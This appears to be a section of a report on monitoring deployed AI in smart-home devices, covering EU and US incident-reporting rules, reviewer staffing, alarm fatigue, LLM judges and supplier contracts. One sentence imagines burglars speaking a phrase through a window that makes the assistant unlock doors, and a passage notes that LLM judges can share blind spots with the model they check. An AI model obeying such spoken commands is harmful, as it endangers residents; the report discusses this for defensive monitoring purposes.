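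AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The 2026 regulation excludes AI that has no safety role and serves only convenience, automation or user assistance. It also excludes products that need the outside assessment only because of their radio. The example fleet's heating assistant therefore probably falls outside the Act. However, the convenience exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health, so a system that could leave a frail person's bedroom at 14 °C is harder to classify.

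For factory machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including monitoring and incident reporting, into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that replaces its model every few months may struggle to show that the design hasn't changed significantly.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the reporting deadlines. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system probably caused it, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because EU medical-device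 rules already require reports of injuries.

The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company should therefore save the faulty version and its traces and send a short first report before it starts experimenting. It can switch homes to fixed rules right away, because that should leave the evidence intact.

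Guidance on incident reporting and monitoring plans is still incomplete. The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments on the draft incident guidance until 7 November 2025, although the Act required the final version by 2 August that year. Advice on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

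When a company rents its model, the supplier may have reporting duties too. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes a separate article requiring suppliers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

The Cyber Resilience Act already applies to far more household devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

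ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) that the duty also applies to organizations that support open-source software, to the extent that they help develop such products. The Act's wider security requirements follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

The manufacturer would not have to report the firmware fault in the example fleet under this Act, because a delayed temperature reading isn't a security incident. If burglars had found a phrase that made the assistant unlock doors when they said it through a window, the manufacturer would probably have 24 hours to send the warning.

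In the United States, Part 803 of the FDA's regulations gives medical-device manufacturers 30 calendar days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same limit applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Manufacturers have five work days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally report that within 10 working days, so a software update that repairs a glucose monitor can require a report.

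US law doesn't treat software as a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A wristband assistant that suggests a walk is therefore outside medical device rules, but it is probably covered if it tells the wearer that an irregular heartbeat is nothing to worry about.

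## Staff, division of labour and cost

A company that has to diagnose a fault, repair it and perhaps report it within 24 hours needs people who can do each of those jobs. The table divides the work by the knowledge each task requires.

| Work | What the person has to know | A task in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Device reliability | Firmware, sensors, batteries and clocks | Discovering that a sensor reports a 30-minute average |
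| Data and model engineering | Traces, statistics and how models behave | Setting alarm thresholds and running the nightly test prompts |
| Output review | The product's rules and ordinary household life | Comparing a camera description with the clip |
| Safety and privacy judgement | Likely injuries, the law and what residents agreed to | Deciding whether to put 100,000 homes on fixed heating schedules |
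| Knowledge of the setting | Heating systems, factory processes or patient care | Recognizing that 14 °C is dangerous for a frail resident |

Knowledge of the setting is probably the easiest expertise to leave out, because nobody needs it to build the monitor. A data engineer would ignore a bedroom that stays at 14 °C because that is within the permitted range, but a heating engineer or a nurse would ask who sleeps there. In a factory, a technician has this kind of knowledge, such as how much a machine normally shakes when it starts.

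In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still choose the measurements and investigate what the alarms mean. A company that buys a monitoring tool should therefore expect to need staff before the tool is running and after it raises an alarm.

### Staffing the review of outputs

Suppose the company wants people to check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs a day, at two minutes each. That takes about 33 hours. Few people can read carefully for a whole working day, so if each reviewer reads for six hours, the job takes six people each day. Covering all seven days takes 233 hours a week. A reviewer who works five days provides 30 of those hours, so the company needs about eight people, or nine once it allows for holidays and illness.

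These figures are illustrative, and the reading time matters most. Two minutes is reasonable if the reviewer has to watch a clip or compare a message with its trace, but a short spoken reply might take 20 seconds. If half the sample is short replies, five people are enough for seven days.

Assuming also that each reviewer costs $50,000 a year in total, eight reviewers cost $400,000 a year, or $1.10 per output reviewed and $4 a year for each home in the example fleet. The precision of an estimated error rate depends on sample size and hardly at all on fleet size, so a manufacturer with 2,000 homes would need the same eight people for the same precision, at $200 a year per home.

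### On-call engineers and false alarms

Someone also has to respond at night. Keeping an engineer awake and ready at all times takes at least five people, because four working 40 hours each cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours. Alternatively, six engineers could take week-long turns on call by phone. One person is unlikely to understand both the firmware and the model, but the engineer on call doesn't have to find the cause overnight. They only need a tested way to switch homes to the fallback and the authority to use it without waking a manager.

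False alarms can take more time than reviewing does. The home-by-home CUSUM described earlier raises 108 of them a day across the fleet, which take 27 hours to investigate at 15 minutes each. False alarms also make people less likely to respond to the next alarm, an effect called alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Most measurements of it come from hospitals.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York. Over three and a half years, their software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who received five per visit would accept about half as large a share as one who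 received three. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time either, although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own results compare different clinicians, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding about repeats suggests combining duplicate alarms as an inexpensive improvement. If firmware 2.4 sets off alarms in thousands of homes, the engineer should receive one alarm that names the firmware and lists the homes.

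Bedside monitors resemble home devices because their alarms come from sensors. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses* cites earlier research that found about 820 device alarms per intensive-care patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and other studies in which more than 80% required no action. A study of a newborn unit in Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms from pulse and blood-oxygen monitors. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but some brief drops in oxygen are real. A similar delay would be more suitable for a radiator's alarms than for a door lock's.

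*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and found that wearable monitors helped staff recognize earlier that a patient was getting worse, but also produced too many alarms. Frequent alarms may harm staff. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout, though it drew on only a few studies, and a correlation can't show which one causes the other.

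Training may help, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of intensive-care alarms that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after nurses attended workshops. False alarms fell from about 550 to 255, but true alarms rose from about 140 to 260. Workshops wouldn't make more patients deteriorate, so something else probably also changed between the two periods.

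Software companies have the same problem on a larger scale. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. More than 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. Many alerts came from thresholds set within the normal range, scheduled nightly restarts, or several rules that checked the same thing, and one system had 59,607 rules.

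The researchers built a filter that adds an invented alert to every minute of the record and learns which real alerts keep appearing with it. Alerts that are nearly always present are of little use for identifying failures. The filter removed 94.8% of alerts, though at that rate a system producing 200 a minute would still have about ten left. That figure doesn't show whether any of the discarded alerts signalled real problems. An LLM then suggested 1,174 improvements to the rules, and engineers accepted 375 of them. Even with good software, someone who knows the system has to decide which alerts to give up.

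Who receives an alarm matters as well as how many there are. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that arrived at the wrong moment or had little to do with their role. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. In the example fleet, an alert about a flat sensor battery should go to the resident or customer support, and never to the engineer on call. The company can record what people did after each alarm, and repair or retire any that nobody has acted on in three months. Before doing so, it should check whether the alarm guards against something rare and serious, since such an alarm can work properly and still go years without being needed.

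### Human reviewers and LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade far more outputs than eight people can. If each judgment cost a tenth of a cent, judging a 1% sample of the fleet's outputs would cost $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. Judging all 20 million daily outputs would cost $7.3 million a year, about 18 times as much as the human team. Actual prices vary widely with the model and the number of images.

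An LLM judge also responds in seconds, so it can hold back a doubtful message before a resident hears it, whereas a human reviewer will usually see the output the next day. But even an LLM can be too slow for very large streams. Yu and colleagues decided against using one to filter raw alerts because of cost and delay, and used it only to summarize the remaining alerts and improve the rules.

Even when the judge costs little to run, checking the outputs it flags can be expensive. If it flags 4% of the 1% sample, people have to check 8,000 outputs a day. At two minutes each, that would take more than 60 reviewers. The company therefore has to raise the judge's threshold or have people read only a sample of what it flags.

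The judge and the model may also fail on the same images, especially if the same supplier provides both models. People make different mistakes. They skim porch clips when they get tired and may accept a fluent description too readily. Naveed and colleagues report that researchers have done little to test whether LLM judges stay reliable across different models, subjects and changing conditions, or whether they agree with experts. Of the 50 sources in their review that covered generative AI, 33 were websites for tools.

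Which mix is best depends on the number of outputs and the harm a mistake could do.

| Mix | Where it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People only | A pilot with 50 homes, or advice to patients | Slow, and misses rare errors in a large fleet |
| Judge only | Tone, length and other low-risk qualities | Nobody notices when the judge gets worse |
| Judge first, then people | Most large fleets | People see mainly the errors that the judge can recognize |
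| Fixed rules, then judge, then people | Homes with many readings to check against | Someone has to maintain the rules for every new device |

The example fleet should use the last of these, and it should not limit human review to flagged outputs. Of the 1,000 outputs that people review each day, it might choose 500 at random, 300 that the judge flagged and 100 high-risk outputs that the judge passed, such as replies about medicines. The remaining 100 would be outputs that another reviewer had already graded, to measure how often reviewers disagree.

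If the judge also grades the 500 random outputs each day, the company can use them to estimate both the error rate and the share of errors the judge catches. At a true error rate of 2.6%, the sample contains about 390 wrong outputs a month, enough to estimate the error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point and the share caught to within about four points. The company needs that share to correct the judge's figures for the judge's mistakes.

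### What each company can see

Even a full team may lack the record it needs, because several companies and the household each hold part of it.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Requests and outputs from many customers, and changes to the model | Whether the room got warmer |
| Device maker | Firmware, device states, complaints and returned products | Changes to a rented model |
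| Platform, such as a smart-home service | The device list, commands and connection errors | Faults inside a device |
| Installer | Where the sensor is, and the state of the boiler and wiring | Anything after the visit |
| Owner or resident | Whether the room is cold and what they meant by a request | Versions, traces and other homes |

Suppose the living-room sensor reads 21 °C because it is on a shelf above the radiator. The installer would recognize the mistake at once but is no longer there. The resident knows that the room is cold, the platform has a record of correct commands, and the model supplier has a record of a sensible response to the reading. The device maker is the most likely to connect these facts, because it receives the complaint and can ask for a photograph of the room.

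Rao and colleagues cite papers that describe promises of privacy to business customers, trade secrets and the fear of lawsuits as obstacles to companies sharing what they know. The developer of a model may not know how people use it unless the company that built the product collects that information and passes it on. Responsibility is unclear too. People at the NIST workshops asked who should do the monitoring, who should repair a fault, and whether the person who finds one has the power to act.

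A device maker can settle some of this in its contract with the model supplier, which should cover at least these points:

- The supplier gives notice of changes to the model, its safety filters and the software that serves it, and returns the exact version with each answer.
- The device maker may test the service regularly and keep the results.
- Both companies record the same trace number and keep their records for an agreed period, such as 30 days.
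- The previous version stays available for several months after a replacement, so that the device maker can roll back.
- Each company names a person to contact about incidents and a time limit for replying. If the device maker has 24 hours to warn the authorities, the supplier can't take three days to answer.
- The contract states which records the companies may exchange after an incident, and the household's consent covers that exchange.

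The platform needs similar terms. The installer can leave a dated photograph and a note of each sensor's position. Naveed and colleagues recommend that each company decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alarms, and who may change its settings or approve a response. When a fault involves several parts of the system, one person should coordinate the investigation. For the example fleet, someone at the device maker is the natural choice, since residents will call that company first.

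### What a small manufacturer can do

A thermostat maker with three engineers and devices in 2,000 homes probably can't negotiate any of this with a large model supplier, so it should choose one whose standard terms allow testing and whose service lets it pin a version. The hourly model checks cost less than a dollar a year, and the nightly test prompts are affordable too. Open-source software is also available, including 22 of the 60 monitoring tools that Naveed and colleagues list.

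Staff time is the main limit on monitoring. One engineer who reads for an hour a day can check 30 outputs, or 900 a month. Even if none of those 900 is harmful, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 300, which would mean more than 1,300 harmful outputs a day from 2,000 homes. An engineer reading at that rate will find common faults but can't show that serious ones are rare.

A small company therefore has to rely more on limiting what the model can do. It can let the model suggest a temperature within a narrow range, use fixed rules for anything dangerous, and store traces on the hub until a customer complains. It can pay a heating engineer for a few hours a month to look at odd cases. If nobody can answer the phone at night, the model shouldn't control a lock or the only heater in a house. An automatic switch to the fallback is more useful to this company than another dashboard.

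### Evidence on budgets and staffing

A rough annual budget for the example fleet might total about $1.7 million, or $17 per home. Eight reviewers would cost $400,000, and six engineers at $150,000 each would cost $900,000. Two safety and privacy specialists at the same rate as the engineers would add $300,000, a half-time heating specialist $50,000, and the LLM judge $73,000. All these prices are assumptions, and the total excludes storage, office costs and managers' time.

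Surveys are better evidence that monitoring is expensive than of how much it costs. Participants in the NIST workshops said comprehensive monitoring is expensive, particularly when it needs people or when AI agents carry out long tasks. One said that customers have to want monitoring, or they have no reason to pay for it. Others mentioned pressure to release products quickly, a lack of incentives to report incidents, and trouble hiring experts and training existing staff. One warned that a company without enough expertise risks "blind spots and overconfidence." Field studies are also slow, since approval alone can take months. Rao and colleagues recorded these opinions but didn't measure how common each problem was or how much it cost.

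Evidence from hospitals isn't a much firmer basis for a budget. Shaw and colleagues found that studies of wearable monitors often left out infrastructure and training costs, and that researchers mostly inferred the savings rather than measuring them.

Two reviews of monitoring practice, by overlapping teams, show why so much manual work remains. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, examined 136 studies, 18 of which tested an approach in industry or with practitioners. Few offered more automation. Several methods needed engineers to set thresholds and specialists to label data, and assumed the specialists were always right. The guidelines that could have saved companies some of this effort were scattered, incomplete and often out of date.

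Of the 94 sources in the November 2026 review, eight reported the cost of monitoring as a problem and 14 offered ways to reduce it, such as smaller judge models and better sampling. Thirty reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, but only ten offered any help with these, mostly simpler dashboards and written procedures. Vendors claim their tools save staff time. According to one tool's website, the tool helps engineers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but Naveed and colleagues class this as a claim without a formal evaluation.

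Device makers get even less guidance than other companies. Only one of the 94 sources covered models running on devices at the edge of a network, and it concerned safety-critical systems. A company planning a team for 100,000 homes will have to start with estimates like those above, then record for a few months how long staff spend on each review and alarm.
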